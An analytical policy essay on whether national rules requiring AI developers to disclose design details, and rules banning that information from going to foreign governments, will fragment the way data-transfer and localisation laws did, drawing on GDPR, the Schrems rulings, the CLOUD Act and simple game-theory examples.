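# Will rules on AI algorithms fragment as data rules did?

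## The forecast and what would confirm it

Algorithm disclosure means giving a government information about how a developer built, trained or tested an AI system. Governments want this information because they have to judge whether a product discriminates, misleads its users or could help someone make a weapon, and the developer usually knows far more about the product than they do. Compelled disclosure is disclosure required by law. A sharing ban prohibits a developer from giving the same information to another government. Large developers sell in many countries, so several governments' rules can apply to the same company and model.

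In March 2024 Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, forecast in the *Foreign Affairs* article *A World Divided Over Artificial Intelligence* that governments would go for both. Others were more hopeful about cooperation. In November 2023 China, the United States and the European Union had signed a communiqué on the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt had proposed an expert panel, modelled on the UN's climate panel, to tell governments what AI could do. Huq thought the conduct of the great powers made cooperation less likely. Most of his article concerns computer chips, technical standards and data, with two paragraphs on algorithms near the end.

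### Huq's argument

Set out in steps, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Rules on data fragmented. Governments that once argued about how freely data should cross borders came to restrict it, each in its own way.
2. Rules on algorithms are in their infancy, and will probably take the same path.
3. Governments will come to understand how much depends on design decisions, the choices by which a developer shapes a system's behaviour.
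4. They will therefore try to force firms to disclose those decisions, and also try to prohibit firms from sharing them with other governments.
5. As the legal order splits, it becomes harder to gather information and assess the risks of AI, and some global remedies, such as an intergovernmental panel, may become impossible.

Step 4 contains two predictions, and step 3 supports only one of them. A government that learns how much a design decision matters has a reason to ask for it, but it has a reason to keep other governments from asking only if it also sees them as rivals who would gain from the answer. That premise comes from the rest of the article. Huq describes American licensing of advanced chips from October 2022, China's response in August 2023 with controls on gallium and germanium, and a European AI law that relies on European standards bodies rather than international ones. The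 predicted ban on sharing therefore depends on rivalry as much as on the precedent of data rules. Where rivalry is weak, as between Britain and Canada, the argument gives little reason to expect a ban.

Huq also worded his forecast cautiously. He wrote that states are "likely to try" and set no date, so even a failed bill to ban sharing would count in his favour, and the absence of a ban after less than three years does not refute him. In a later talk, *The International and Geopolitical Context of AI Regulation*, he allowed that regimes may converge on common solutions, within limits that conflict between the United States and China will set.

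Part of step 5 already has a counterexample, because the United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, spoke to the Security Council in September 2026, according to *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026). The panel's existence doesn't show that its members can learn what developers tell their own governments, which is the question Huq's argument is really about.

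### The evidence in March 2024

Huq could point to three sets of disclosure rules and to American trade policy. The draft EU AI Act, as summarised in the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (January 2024), would require developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to a new AI Office on request and publish a summary of their training content. Developers whose models posed "systemic risks" would also have to report serious incidents. The bill was nearly law by 13 March 2024, when members voted for it by 523 to 46, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) required services able to sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms, and required any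 provider under inspection to explain its training data and "algorithm mechanisms". In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the largest models on their training activities, on who held the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and on red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Abroad, the United States had been arguing against such demands. The digital trade chapter of its agreement with Mexico and Canada, published in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, bars each government from requiring access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of sale, though a regulator may still demand access for a specific investigation. The US Trade Representative's office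 advertised this as protection against "forced disclosure" in *The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement Fact Sheet*. Huq commented that the United States seemed to demand disclosure at home while forbidding it overseas.

These rules were fair evidence that governments wanted to see inside AI systems, but not of sharing bans, because none of them contained one. The trade clause limits what governments may demand and leaves developers free to tell any regulator whatever they like. China's measures impose secrecy on the officials and other bodies that take part in inspections, but not on the firm being inspected. The American order required companies to report to the government but did not limit what they told anyone else. Huq therefore had the analogy with data and the general climate of rivalry to support the second half of his forecast, but no example from AI law. The American evidence for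 the first half did not last, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* confirms.

### A design decision, and what else there is to disclose

Huq's own example of a design decision is the precise metric that an AI system is meant to optimise. A video recommender shows why a government might care about this choice. The system predicts how a viewer will respond to each video and puts the highest-scoring one first. Its developer has to decide whether to base the score on, for example, the minutes a person watches or the satisfaction they report afterwards.

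Suppose that video A would hold a viewer for 20 minutes and earn a rating of 2 out of 5, while video B would hold the same viewer for 8 minutes and earn 4.5. A system that maximises watch time shows A. One that maximises satisfaction shows B. Many developers would blend the two. Put both measures on a scale from 0 to 1, with 20 minutes as the top of the first, and let *w* be the importance of watch time:

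score = *w* × watch time + (1 − *w*) × satisfaction

Video A then scores 0.4 + 0.6*w* and video B scores 0.9 − 0.5*w*, so A wins whenever *w* is above about 0.45. Raising *w* from 0.4 to 0.5 changes what the viewer sees and, across millions of viewers, what a country watches. An outsider would need to study a great many recommendations to work out *w*, though the developer could state it in a sentence.

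A competitor could also use that sentence to copy a setting that took years of trials to find, and a foreign propaganda office could use it to make videos that suit the formula. The same fact can therefore give a government reason both to demand its disclosure and to forbid sharing it.

Objectives are only one of the things a developer might reveal. In rough order, from what gives away least of the system to what gives away most, they are:

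1. Test results: how the model performed on particular trials, such as whether it helped testers find and exploit flaws in software. These tell a government what a system can do and very little about how to build one.
2. Training-data summaries: the kinds and sources of material the model learned from. The summary in the draft EU Act was to be comprehensive but not technically detailed, with trade secrets in mind.
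3. Objectives: what the developer trained the system to optimise, and how it traded one goal against another.
4. Architecture: the size and arrangement of the network. Officials may ask about this under Executive Order 14409, a voluntary American scheme of 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.
5. Source code: the instructions that programmers wrote to train and run the system.
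6. Model weights: together with the architecture, these make up a working model, and whoever holds them can run it, alter it or pass it on. One model can have several sets. NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, distinguishes those from the first round of training, from checkpoints along the way and from later fine-tuning.

The list is ordered by how much of the system a recipient could rebuild, not by how much a regulator would learn. Nobody can simply read a model's objective from its billions of weights, and a frank page of test results may do more for public safety than all of the source code. Some material at the mild end would still be dangerous in itself, such as a full record of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon. But in general, a government can closely guard the bottom of the list with little harm to safety abroad, while a ban that extended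 up to test results would do much more damage. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report who possessed the weights and how they were protected, but not to hand over the weights.

### Divergent and conflicting rules

Writers on AI policy use "fragmentation" for almost any difference between national rules. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) applies the word to regions that set different priorities, and to the gap between binding laws and voluntary frameworks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* calls the rules of the EU, China, the American states and dozens of other countries "incompatible", but also advises companies to learn to navigate them. Companies could hardly do that if obeying one set of rules meant breaking another.

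Most of these rules are divergent, meaning that they differ but a developer can obey them all at once. In 2024, for example, the draft EU Act presumed a systemic risk in models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, while the American order set its general reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Had both applied together, the developer of a model that took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have had extra duties in the EU but no report to file in the United States. Such differences are a nuisance and they add up, though every government still gets the information it asked for. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) argues that divergence among the EU, the United States and China raises compliance costs, creates uncertainty about liability and adds pressure to keep data inside national borders.

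Two countries' rules conflict when a developer cannot obey both because one demands what the other forbids. Suppose country B requires companies to disclose the training objective of every recommender on its market, and country A forbids its companies to give that objective to a foreign authority. A company from A then has to leave B's market, break one of the two laws or build a separate product for B. If it leaves, B's regulator learns nothing. The two rules conflict only if they cover the same item. A ban on sharing source code does not hinder a regulator who asks only for test results, and compelled disclosure in fifty countries creates no conflict if none of them bans sharing. Huq's two predictions therefore matter in combination, and a count of differing AI laws, however high, does not confirm them.

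### Three bans that are easy to confuse

Governments also restrict foreigners' access to AI in ways that look like Huq's sharing ban and are something else.

One is a ban on use. Froman reports in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that in June 2026 the US government invoked export controls to keep "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States" from using Anthropic's most capable models. Export controls require a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreigners. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) treats the episode as a warning to American developers that they can lose their main product with little notice. A ban like this can hinder a foreign regulator, because its staff can no longer try the model themselves, but it does not in itself forbid the company to send that regulator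 a report on how the model behaves.

Another is a ban on transferring technology, which stops a developer from sending abroad the weights, code and perhaps training methods needed to make or run a system. It is usually meant to keep these from foreign companies or armies that would use them. Huq instead forecast a ban on disclosure, which would stop a developer from informing a foreign regulator about a system even if it is already on sale in the regulator's country.

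A transfer ban can also work as a sharing ban for the items it covers, whatever its drafters intended. A licensing rule for "technology", for example, may be broad enough to cover a document explaining a training method, whether it goes to a competitor or to a safety inspector. A law's name is therefore not enough to show what it restricts. That depends on which items it lists, who may not receive them, and whether it exempts disclosure to public authorities.

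### Four tests

The forecast comes down to four claims that the record can bear out or contradict.

1. Compulsory disclosure spreads. More governments place a legal duty on developers to hand over information about their systems, and those that have such duties keep them. Voluntary schemes do not count, though they may grow into duties.
2. The contents differ. Governments ask for different items from the list above, or for the same items in forms that do not match. Since Huq expected them to go after design decisions in particular, a world in which they all collected test results and none asked about objectives would fit him badly.
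3. Laws ban sharing with other governments. A statute, regulation, licence condition or official order stops a developer telling a foreign authority what it has told its own, or a government makes a serious attempt to bring in such a rule. This is the most distinctive of Huq's claims, since many people in 2024 expected AI laws to multiply and to vary.
4. Regulators in fact lack the information. A sharing ban may exist on paper while the facts travel anyway, because the developer publishes them or because one government passes them to another. Equally, a regulator may be in the dark where no ban exists, if it never asked, if its staff could not interpret the answer, or if the company preferred to keep quiet. Ignorance of that sort is a real problem for safety, but it supports Huq only where a legal barrier is the cause.

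## How data regulation fragmented

In the precedent Huq relied on, governments at first mostly left data alone. *The Transnational Data Governance Problem* (Arner, Castellano and Selga, 2022) describes three decades in which data moved freely across the internet, on an American model of light regulation and free trade. Europe was a partial exception, because a 1995 EU directive barred companies from sending personal data to countries that did not protect it adequately. But in 2000 the European Commission accepted that American companies met this standard if they signed up to privacy principles called Safe Harbor, so the data kept flowing.

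### European conditions and the Schrems rulings

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives companies three ways to send personal data out of the EU (Giardini and Bossard, 2025, *Geopolitical Tensions in Digital Policy*). The easiest is an "adequacy decision", by which the European Commission allows data to flow to a country without further safeguards. Where there is none, a company can use standard contractual clauses, ready-made terms that bind the recipient to European standards. Failing that, it needs a narrow exception, such as the person's explicit consent. The GDPR does not require anyone to keep data in Europe.

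The Court of Justice of the EU has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained about Facebook's transfers after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about surveillance by American intelligence agencies. In 2015 the court struck down the Safe Harbor decision in *Schrems I*. The EU and the United States negotiated a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016, which the court struck down in 2020 in *Schrems II*. Both times the court found that American surveillance fell short of EU standards on privacy and redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

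The 2020 ruling left standard contractual clauses in place, but data exporters had to check whether the receiving country's law would make the clauses ineffective. This test was difficult for Meta, Facebook's parent company, because a contract between two companies cannot bind an intelligence agency. The Irish data protection regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for unlawful transfers it made after the ruling, and Meta appealed.

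Other countries have their own conditions, and some have enforced them against AI models as well as databases. South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese payments company Alipay to destroy AI models containing personal information transferred to China in breach of Korean law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows*.

### Localisation in China and India

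Data localisation is a requirement to store or process data inside a country. China introduced it on a large scale in 2017, when its Cybersecurity Law required operators of critical infrastructure to keep personal information and "important data" in the country and to pass a security assessment before exporting any of it. In 2021, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law extended controls on data exports to many more companies. Foreign companies cannot sell cloud services in China directly and have to work through a Chinese partner (Geist, 2026, *The Global Battle for Data Control*).

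India started with the payments industry. In 2018 its central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, ordered payment companies to store all their payment data in the country, saying its supervisors needed unhindered access. A broader 2019 bill would have kept "critical" personal data in India too, but the government withdrew it in 2022.

The Indian bank's reason is a common one. The OECD paper *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023) lists five reasons governments give for localisation: privacy, access for regulators, national security, data security, and help for domestic industry. It warns that the stated reason may not be the real one. Two possible purposes matter for Huq's argument, because keeping data on a domestic server can make it easier for the home government to reach and harder for foreign governments.

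### Laws that block foreign authorities

Localisation rules govern where data is kept, while blocking rules forbid companies to hand information to a foreign authority without domestic approval or a treaty. France passed a blocking rule for commercial documents in 1968, before the internet existed. Three provisions are now the main blocking rules for data.

Under **Article 48 of the GDPR**, a foreign court or administrative authority's order that a company hand over personal data has no force in the EU unless it rests on an international agreement. This is usually a mutual legal assistance treaty, which lets prosecutors in one country ask the authorities of another to obtain evidence for them. Article 48 leaves the GDPR's other grounds for transfer open, so a company may still be able to comply lawfully if one of the narrow exceptions applies.

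Article 36 of China's Data Security Law prohibits organisations and individuals in China from giving foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies any data stored in the country, personal or not, without the approval of the Chinese authorities. It lists no exceptions. Violators can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000), and in serious cases a company can lose its licence.

Article 32 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, extends the European approach to non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. Providers must take technical, legal and organisational steps to prevent foreign governments from gaining access that would conflict with EU or national law. They may obey a foreign order that rests on a treaty. Without a treaty, they may obey only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific, reasoned and proportionate, lets the provider object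 before a court, and lets the court consider interests that EU law protects. Even then, they may hand over only the minimum amount of data.

These articles are data law's closest equivalent to Huq's sharing ban, but they differ in strictness. A company can apply the European conditions to its own case and argue about them in court, whereas the Chinese article leaves the decision to officials. The United States also has an older blocking rule in its Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally prohibits American providers from giving the contents of people's messages to foreign governments.

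### A US warrant for data in Frankfurt

Suppose an American cloud company stores a Munich retailer's emails and stock records in a Frankfurt data centre. A New York prosecutor investigating a fraud obtains a warrant for the mailbox of one of the retailer's employees and serves it on the cloud company's headquarters.

American law requires the company to comply with the warrant. The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their possession, custody or control, wherever they store it. Congress passed it while the Supreme Court was considering Microsoft's refusal to hand over emails stored in Dublin. If the company ignores the warrant, a judge can hold it in contempt.

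European law pulls the other way. The mailbox is full of personal data, so Article 48 applies, and an unlawful transfer can cost the company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. If the prosecutor wanted the stock records too, Article 32 of the Data Act would come in. The company has several possible ways out:

1. It can ask the prosecutor to approach the retailer instead, or to send a request to Germany under the legal assistance treaty. If the German authorities then order the disclosure, the company breaks neither country's law, but this may take months.
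2. It may be unable to read the mailbox. If only the retailer holds the encryption key, the company has nothing intelligible to hand over. The CLOUD Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt.
3. It can look for an exception in the GDPR, such as an important public interest that EU or German law recognises. European regulators interpret these exceptions narrowly.
4. It can ask the American court to cancel or narrow the warrant. The CLOUD Act gives providers 14 days to object that disclosure would break foreign law, but only if the foreign country has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States and the customer is neither American nor living there. The EU opened talks on an agreement in 2019 and had not concluded one by 2025. The company would have to fall back on an older doctrine, comity, under which the judge weighs both countries' interests and may still order disclosure.

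The two countries' rules conflict in the strict sense only if all of these fail. That can happen, but less often than the text of the CLOUD Act and Article 48 alone would suggest. If the mailbox had been in Shanghai, the company would have had far fewer options, because Article 36 would have required official approval.

Some governments have decided to avoid the problem by choosing providers that are not subject to American warrants. Canada's procurement agency has proposed that government data stay in Canada, with providers not subject to foreign laws that allow access without Canadian consent. Geist regards this proposal as a direct response to the CLOUD Act. France requires providers that handle sensitive government data to be at least 61 per cent EU-owned and immune from non-EU laws. The CLOUD Act was intended to make it easier to obtain evidence across borders, but it has given other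 countries a reason to restrict foreign access to their data.

### The American turn

For decades the United States argued against restrictions like these. The first Trump administration's trade agreement with Mexico and Canada banned data localisation without exceptions. American negotiators also sought commitments on free data flows at the World Trade Organization (WTO), but withdrew those proposals in October 2023.

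There are two explanations. The US Trade Representative's office said at the time that it wanted room for domestic debate about regulating technology companies. Arun Sukumar and Arindrajit Basu, writing in Gao and Chen's *The Geopolitics of Transnational Data Governance* (2025), give more weight to China. They argue that the US government feared China would exploit open data flows, and preferred informal groupings such as the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, which left it free to act against Chinese companies. Later events fit their account, but trade agreements usually contain security exceptions, so the government could perhaps have restricted China without withdrawing anything.

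In February 2024 President Biden ordered limits on the sale of Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern", and the Justice Department's rule took effect in April 2025. The rule names China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It applies to data in bulk, and the threshold is lower for more sensitive data. For example, it covers the genomes of more than 100 people and the health records of more than 10,000. American companies may not sell such data to these countries or to people and companies tied to them. They may still hire suppliers or take investors from these countries if they meet security requirements.

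The rule allows the same records to go to France or Brazil, provided a buyer there agrees not to resell them to a country of concern, so it is not a localisation law. It also exempts data that a foreign regulator needs to approve a drug or medical device, so an American company can still apply to sell a medicine in China. Its drafters therefore recognised, even in a rule aimed at rivals, that companies have to inform foreign regulators about their products.

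The United States still objects to other countries' restrictions on data. Its 2026 report on trade barriers criticises rules in more than 30 countries, including China's data laws and India's payment-data rule. Geist points out that the report does not mention the CLOUD Act as a cause of any of these rules.

### Counting the restrictions

A popular statistic is that data restrictions more than doubled in four years. *How AI can enable cross-border data sharing in a fragmenting world* (Candelon, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) repeats it for "data flow restrictions" between 2017 and 2021 without naming a source. The figure comes from *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally, What They Cost* (2021), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns against localisation. ITIF compared its new tally with one from its own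 earlier report (ITIF, 2017).

The doubling refers to localisation measures, not to all data restrictions. ITIF's count included "de facto" localisation, meaning rules so burdensome or uncertain that companies store data locally instead of transferring it. Deciding which rules qualify takes judgement. Del Giovane and her OECD colleagues counted only explicit requirements to store or process data domestically, as did an earlier OECD mapping that techUK's *Mapping Data Localisation Measures* summarises.

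Two later counts measure other things. Giardini and Bossard used the Digital Policy Alert database, which records "developments", including drafts, guidelines and enforcement actions as well as laws. The newest count, in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026), is of countries whose conditions on data transfer are at least as strict as the GDPR's. A language model graded the strictness of each country's main privacy law on a seven-step scale, and a human reviewer agreed with its grades on all 20 laws in a random sample.

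| Source | What it counted | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | Explicit and de facto localisation | 2017 | 67 measures in 35 countries |
| ITIF | The same | 2021 | 144 measures in 62 countries |
| OECD mapping, in techUK | Explicit localisation | 2021 | 92 measures in 39 countries |
| Del Giovane and colleagues | Explicit localisation | Early 2023 | 96 measures in 40 countries |
| Giardini and Bossard | Localisation developments, including drafts and guidelines | April 2025 | 81, of which 64 adopted or in force |
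| Kässi and Lehdonvirta | Countries with transfer laws at least as strict as the GDPR | End of 2024 | 71 of 158 |

The wide definition gives 50% more measures for 2021 than the narrow one. The total also grew more slowly on the OECD's definition, taking roughly eight years to double rather than four, since about half of its 96 measures appeared after 2015. Both counts rose, and the OECD found that the rules were getting stricter. By early 2023, more than two-thirds of the measures combined local storage with a ban on sending the data abroad. Explicit localisation measures in South-East Asia rose from two in 2012 to 12 in 2023, according to the OECD's *Maximising the benefits of cross-border data flow regulation*.

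Counting rules gives equal weight to a requirement to keep a copy of data at home and a ban on all data exports, although their costs are very different. OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) estimates from an economic model that global output would fall by less than 0.1 per cent if every country required local storage but let data leave, and by 4.5 per cent if every country fully restricted its data flows. Removing all regulation of data flows would reduce output by nearly 1 per cent, because people and companies would trust foreign services less. Open flows with safeguards produced the best result in the model, a gain of about 1.8 per cent. These are rough scenarios rather than forecasts, but they suggest that the severity of the rules matters more than their number.

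### Repairs

Governments have repaired some of the damage, mostly in pairs or small groups.

The EU and the United States are on their third arrangement for data transfers, the Data Privacy Framework of July 2023. The United States promised to limit surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints from Europeans. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, sued to annul the Commission's decision approving the framework, partly because the review court belongs to the executive branch. The EU's General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October, as Digital Policy Alert's *Latombe filed appeal against General Court dismissal of challenge* records. Latombe also had to show that the decision affected him directly, according to EU Law Analysis (2025), so the case might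 end without settling whether the American safeguards are good enough.

Meanwhile the safeguards have weakened. In January 2025 President Trump removed several members of the board that oversees them, leaving it without a quorum. In 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces companies' promises under the framework, cannot be independent of the president. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, says in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling has major implications for transfers. Duball (2026) reported in November, in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, that the American and European officials in charge of the framework disagree. These officials have an obvious interest in saying so, and the courts struck down both Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield despite the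 Commission's confidence in them.

CLOUD Act agreements deal with the problem in the Frankfurt example more directly. Each government lifts its blocking rules for the other, so police investigating a serious crime can send an order straight to a provider in the partner country. Britain's agreement has been in force since October 2022 and Australia's since January 2024. Both countries are close intelligence allies of the United States, and the Act allows agreements only with countries whose laws, in the US government's judgment, adequately protect privacy and civil liberties.

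The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, launched in June 2025, grew out of an Asia-Pacific scheme of 2011. Companies can obtain a certificate to show that they meet common privacy standards. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Britain have joined the group behind the rules even though they already have adequacy decisions from the EU. But a certificate does not satisfy the GDPR or protect against a warrant.

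China loosened its rules in March 2024. Many companies that export only small amounts of ordinary personal data no longer need a security assessment or a standard contract. Free-trade zones may also draw up "negative lists", and data not on those lists can leave without these procedures. Data Stewards' *Recent Developments in Data Access Policy* (2026) describes the detailed rules China has since added for certifying exporters. These changes help companies move data for business, but they don't alter Article 36, so foreign courts and police can't get data any more easily than before.

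India's 2023 data protection act allows transfers to any country the government has not specifically restricted, and Kässi and Lehdonvirta place it among the least strict regimes on their scale. But the central bank's rule on payment data still applies, and regulations of November 2025 let the government order large companies to keep specified personal data in India.

Trade agreements have helped a little. By late 2022, 27 agreements involving 32 countries banned data localisation requirements, though some let each government judge whether it qualifies for an exception. But *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026), from South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, argues that such bans can endanger policies on privacy, security and tax.

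A less restrictive approach lets companies store data abroad as long as regulators can get access to it. Danish companies may keep their accounts abroad if the authorities can readily obtain them. Since 2021, Brazil has let banks use cloud services in countries whose supervisors have an agreement to exchange information with its central bank. The OECD counted 12 rules of this general type in 2022, mostly in rich countries.

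### Who was restricted, and why

Almost all of these rules restrict companies sending data to other companies or to their own servers abroad. The main exceptions are the few blocking rules, so data law offers much less precedent for Huq's sharing ban than the totals in the table suggest.

Rivalry also explains less of the history than Huq's argument requires. It accounts for the American rule of 2025 and part of China's policy, but the court's most disruptive rulings stopped data transfers between allies, even though the European Commission had approved them. Privacy law was enough to create that barrier, without either government wanting to withhold information from the other. If AI rules followed the same course, a law with some other aim might end up banning sharing where Huq's reasoning gives little cause to expect a ban.

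Governments have rarely withdrawn data localisation measures. The OECD found that three had been revoked by early 2023, while 96 were in place. Governments have mostly kept their restrictions and negotiated exceptions for particular partners. The United States and China have no CLOUD Act agreement, though their safety regulators might have the greatest need for information from the other country.

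## How far algorithms resemble data

Huq's forecast assumes that the incentives that led governments to restrict data will also apply to how developers build AI systems. In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold analyse such incentives as a game between governments and technology companies, in which each player's best move depends on what the others do.

### A game between governments and companies

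The game begins when one government decides that a new technology harms its citizens and considers a rule against the harm. It normally starts with a rule for conduct inside its own borders, where it has the police, staff and information to make enforcement easy.

Companies then comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity to a country with laxer rules while still serving customers in the first country. Evasion is hard for a carmaker, whose goods a customs officer can seize, and much easier for an online service. Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where the fair-use doctrine protected it, and Europeans could still use the service. AI developers may have a similar option. The EU's AI Act requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU.

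The government can tolerate the evasion or extend its law to conduct abroad, as the United States did with the CLOUD Act.

Some governments attract companies by offering light regulation, as Ireland did within the EU, and leave their neighbours to bear the harm. Others write rules that hinder imports and favour local industry. If several countries apply their laws abroad, a company can no longer avoid them by moving. It has to pay lawyers to interpret each set of rules, and may have to make a different product for each market and end up with separate groups of users who cannot reach one another.

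Where the game ends depends mainly on how far governments disagree and how much companies lose by giving up a single worldwide product. Lancieri and her co-authors distinguish four outcomes:

| Outcome | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate local regimes | Adapting products is cheap, and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection: the same goods sell in Europe and the United States with different warranties |
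| Harmonisation | Separate products are costly, and governments can bridge their differences | Merger review, which competition authorities coordinate through international bodies |
| One bloc's rules spread | Separate products are costly, a large market has strict rules, and other governments do not care enough to insist on their own | Apple's worldwide change to USB-C charging ports after the EU required them |
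| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules, whatever companies lose | Rules on online content, which led Google and Meta to leave China |

They expect AI rules to fragment, with occasional bursts of cooperation. Training a large model is so expensive that developers would lose a great deal by making one for each market, which favours common rules. But governments care so much about leading in AI that they will often accept that loss. Cooperation is most likely within blocs. The United States and Europe, for example, might align some rules and so make isolation more damaging for China. Broad harmonisation would require something like a worldwide consensus that AI threatens humanity.

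In a later summary of the work for the website ProMarket, Lancieri and colleagues applied the game to President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several of the previous administration's safety and transparency measures. They interpreted the order as encouraging companies to move to the United States and giving countries with stricter rules a reason to reconsider them.

The game explains why countries might regulate AI products differently, but Huq predicted more than that. No move in the game lets a government stop a company from informing another government. A sharing ban is a decision about what other governments can know, and the incentives for it are easier to see in a smaller game.

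### Two governments with something to tell

Suppose two governments, North and South, have each found a dangerous flaw in a model built by one of their own companies. Companies in both countries use similar methods, so a warning from either government would help the other find the same flaw at home. The sender would also benefit, because an accident in one country would spread to the other. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each warning is worth 4 points to the government that receives it and 4 to the one that sends it.

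The warning also reveals something about how the sender's model works, which lowers the sender's score by *L*. Sending a warning changes the sender's score by a net 4 − *L*, whatever the other government does. The table lists North's score first and South's second.

| North | South | Scores if a leak costs 6 | Scores if a leak costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Shares | 2, 2 | 7, 7 |
| Shares | Withholds | −2, 4 | 3, 4 |
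| Withholds | Shares | 4, −2 | 4, 3 |
| Withholds | Withholds | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If a leak lowers the sender's score by 6, North does better to withhold whatever South does, so in game theory terms withholding *dominates*. North scores 4 instead of 2 if South shares, and 0 instead of −2 if South withholds. South is in the same position, so both withhold and score 0, although each would have scored 2 if both had shared. If a leak lowers the sender's score by only 1, sharing dominates, and the exchange is stable because neither side gains by stopping. The better choice switches at *L* = 4, where the sender's loss from a leak equals the value it gets from its own warning.

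When *L* is between 4 and 8, both governments would gain from an exchange, but neither has a reason to start one. Repeated exchanges can give them a reason. Suppose the loss from a leak, *L*, is 6, new warnings come up every year, and each government will stop sharing for good if the other does. A government that cheats then gains 4 points once and nothing afterwards. One that keeps sharing gains 2 points a year, for an expected total of 2 / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the exchange survives another year. This total is at least 4 when *p* is at least one half, so sharing can last between governments that expect to keep dealing with each other. If *L* is above 8, both would be worse off for having shared.

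The harm from a leak depends on who receives the information and what the file contains. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that both countries stood to gain from fewer accidents, and that American officials could describe the early devices without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. In terms of the example, the warning was worth a lot to the sender and *L* was small.

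AI safety knowledge is often harder to separate from other knowledge about AI. Bucknall and colleagues point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, which makes the model better behaved but also more capable. Tests of whether a model can help build weapons may expose what the testers know about weapons. Bucknall and colleagues thought research on shared protocols and on ways to verify what others are doing with AI might be the most suitable for rivals to do together, of the areas they examined. They were writing about joint research, but a regulator deciding whether to pass on a company's file faces the same trade-off.

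Withholding information does North little good if South can get it elsewhere. South could ask North's company for it and require an answer as a condition of selling in South. North therefore has a reason to forbid the company to answer, which is Huq's sharing ban. North has no such reason where *L* is small, as it probably would be if South were a close ally. The example suggests that bans would target particular rivals and particular items, much like the American rule on bulk data, rather than prohibit companies from talking to foreign regulators in general.

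### Where the analogy holds

The main motives for restricting data apply to algorithms too. Governments treat both as sources of national power. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, describes a race for "AI sovereignty" in which countries want their own computing infrastructure, data and skilled workers, partly for national security. A design decision that makes a model much better at finding software flaws has obvious military uses, so a government that already keeps health records from a rival would probably not share it.

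The kind of distrust behind the *Schrems* rulings also applies to algorithms. If a government lets a foreign ministry have a training method, the government's own courts cannot supervise what the ministry does with it.

Governments may also want to help domestic companies. They can demand disclosure to look inside a foreign competitor's product, or ban sharing to protect a national champion's lead. Lancieri et al. found that European companies had already used international competition as an argument to get a more favourable AI Act.

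### Where it fails

Banks and cloud providers may send records abroad every second, so a new data restriction disrupts their business at once and they lobby for exceptions. A developer might send a foreign regulator only a few documents for each model, and officials could approve or refuse these one at a time with little effect on trade. A ban on sharing such documents is therefore easier to run than a data restriction, and companies would have less reason to fight it unless it shut them out of a market. Exceptions are also easier to grant, because an official can read every document, which would be impossible with billions of records.

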